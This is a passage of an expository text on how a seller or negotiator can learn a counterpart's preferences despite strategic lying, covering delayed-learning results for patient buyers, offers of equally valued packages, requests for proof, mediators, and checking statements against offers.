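Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, prove a general version of this result. They scale each round's payoff to lie between 0 and 1 and write T_γ for 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the buyer looks. If the seller uses only answers that are at least

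D = T_γ · ln(T_γ / ε)

rounds old, rounded up, the buyer never gains by giving up more than ε in the current round to mislead the seller. The buyer may still lie when its loss would be smaller than ε, so the seller's learning method has to tolerate slightly false answers.

#### The guarantee for a seller

Haghtalab and colleagues apply this to a seller who names a price each round to a buyer whose value never changes. The seller starts with a range of possible values, say 0 to 1, and tests the middle. If the buyer accepts a price of 0.5, the seller allows for a small lie and concludes only that the value is at least 0.25, rather than 0.5 as in an ordinary search. Each test removes a quarter of the range instead of half. Between tests, the seller charges a price low enough for the buyer to accept.

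Compared with what it could have earned from a truthful buyer, the seller's total loss over T rounds is at most proportional to

log T + T_γ · log T_γ

The total loss grows slowly with the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. If the buyer's value varies at random from round to round, the seller has to learn how often the buyer will accept each price. Under some conditions on how the values vary, the total loss is then roughly proportional to √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss still falls towards zero, but more slowly.

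The buyer's patience matters much more. Amin and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that, under any method, the loss must grow at least in proportion to T_γ. In the monthly example, a seller facing a buyer with γ = 0.99 would have to wait 47 years. Waiting is also useless in a single negotiation of ten offers, because the seller would never get to use what it learned.

When the seller doesn't know how patient the buyer is, Haghtalab and colleagues suggest running several copies of the search at once, each with twice the delay of the one before. A patient buyer can mislead copies whose delays are too short, but not those that wait long enough. If the copies produce contradictory ranges for the buyer's value, the seller discards those with the shortest delays until the rest agree. When the buyer's value is fixed, this approach raises the loss to roughly log T × (T_γ + log T).

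The buyer must also believe that the seller will wait. A seller that gets an informative answer would like to use it at once, and a buyer who expects this will mislead the seller as before. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore imagine a third party that controls the flow of information. For example, an online marketplace could record the buyer's answers and pass them to the seller in delayed batches.

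These results are theorems about a buyer who knows the seller's method and calculates the best response, but people may behave differently. Participants in Parco and Murphy's experiment continued to shade their bids even when honesty was the best strategy, so a delay might not make human buyers as truthful as the theory predicts.

### Offering several packages of equal value

A seller can learn about a buyer's priorities by offering packages that are equally good for the seller and letting the buyer choose. In the machine sale, the seller could offer €120,000 with delivery in 2 weeks or about €111,400 with delivery in 10 weeks. Both are worth 0.7 to the seller. The original buyer, whose price weight is 0.3, values the first at 0.7 and the second at 0.13, so it chooses the first.

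The choice is better evidence than an answer to a hypothetical question because the buyer has to accept the result. A buyer pretending to care mostly about price would have to either take the second package, which it values less than the used machine, or refuse both.

The evidence is not very precise, though. If every value rises or falls at a constant rate, a buyer whose price weight is below 0.7 prefers the first package, and one whose price weight is above 0.7 prefers the second. The dividing line is the seller's own price weight, whichever packages it offers, provided it values them equally, so adding more of them would reveal nothing more about the buyer's weights.

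A careful liar can take advantage of this. The buyer who told a mediator that its price weight was 0.7 could choose fast delivery and claim that both packages were equally good. To test this claim, the seller could lower the price of the second package to €110,000, risking only 0.05 of its own utility. A buyer with a price weight of 0.7 would then prefer the second package (0.35 against 0.30), so choosing the first would contradict the claim.

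The offers also reveal information about the seller. If the buyer realises that the seller values the original packages equally, it can work out that about €8,600 is worth as much to the seller as 8 weeks of extra time, and therefore that the seller's price weight is 0.7. The seller learns little about the buyer's reservation value, because the buyer's choice shows that the chosen package is acceptable but not how much worse a deal the buyer would have taken.

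### Asking for proof

A buyer who claims to have a good alternative can sometimes prove it, for example by showing a written quote from another supplier. If every buyer can prove its reservation value, the seller can also learn from buyers who show nothing.

Suppose reservation values of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 are equally likely, and the seller assumes that a buyer who shows no quote has the average value. A buyer at 0.6 shows its quote, because the seller would otherwise underestimate its value. The average among the silent buyers then falls to 0.375, so a buyer at 0.45 also does better to show its quote. Only buyers at 0.3 remain silent, so the seller can identify them.

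This stops working if some buyers have no proof to show. If half the buyers in each group lack documents, the average reservation value among silent buyers is about 0.41. A buyer at 0.3 can then hide its weak alternative by pretending to have no documents. A buyer can also show a genuine quote but leave out a drawback, such as a long delivery time.

Issue weights are harder to prove than alternatives. The buyer could show the seller its idle workshop, but this wouldn't establish whether its weight for delivery was 0.6 or 0.8. The proof could also encourage the seller to demand more for fast delivery. Even accurate information may not make deals more efficient, as Bochet and colleagues found in their experiments.

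### Giving preferences to a mediator

A mediator can collect both sides' preferences privately and propose a deal. If the buyer in the machine sale says it cares mostly about delivery, the mediator can suggest €120,000 and delivery in 2 weeks without telling the seller how badly the buyer needs the machine. This protects the buyer from a seller who would use that information to demand more.

Even with privacy, the buyer can lie to the mediator to get a better proposal. The mediator can choose rules that make honesty the best strategy, but by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, such rules usually prevent some worthwhile trades. Exceptions include the fixed price of 2 when each side has only two possible valuations.

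A simpler method requires less information. The mediator proposes one deal, and each party privately accepts or refuses it. If both accept, they have a deal. Otherwise, the mediator reports only that there is no agreement, so a seller who refused doesn't learn whether the buyer accepted. If this is the last chance to agree, neither party can gain by refusing a deal it prefers to its alternative. But if the parties expect another proposal, either may refuse in the hope of a better one. Random refusals have a similar weakness, because a proposer can exploit them by making a second offer.

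Negotiators may also reject a mediator's help. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* describes data in which most negotiators rejected a supposedly better deal that a system proposed after they had reached an agreement. A mediator involved from the start might do better.

### Checking talk against offers

A negotiator could also give a statement less weight when it doesn't fit the speaker's offers, which are riskier to fake. A Bayesian negotiator could do this by raising the likelihood of each statement to a power between 0 (ignore the statement) and 1 (count it in full), with a lower power for a less consistent speaker.

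In the earlier example, the buyer's statement that delivery is its main concern counted in full and lowered the seller's confidence in a price weight of 0.7 from 95% to about 90%. With a power of 0.5, the statement would lower that confidence only to about 93%. The smaller reduction is sensible if the buyer is lying. But if the seller became so confident by misjudging how fast the buyer was conceding, the check would weaken a true statement because it conflicts with the seller's mistaken estimate.

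A liar can also make its offers match its story, for example by claiming that price matters most and proposing a low price with late delivery. These offers would pass the check, but the other side might accept one and leave the liar with a deal it doesn't want.

Konishi and colleagues proposed such weighting in 2026 but did not test it. The negotiator described in *ASTRA* already makes a similar check. To measure how much the weighting itself helps, researchers would have to run the same negotiator with and without it against honest speakers, careless liars, and liars whose offers support their claims.
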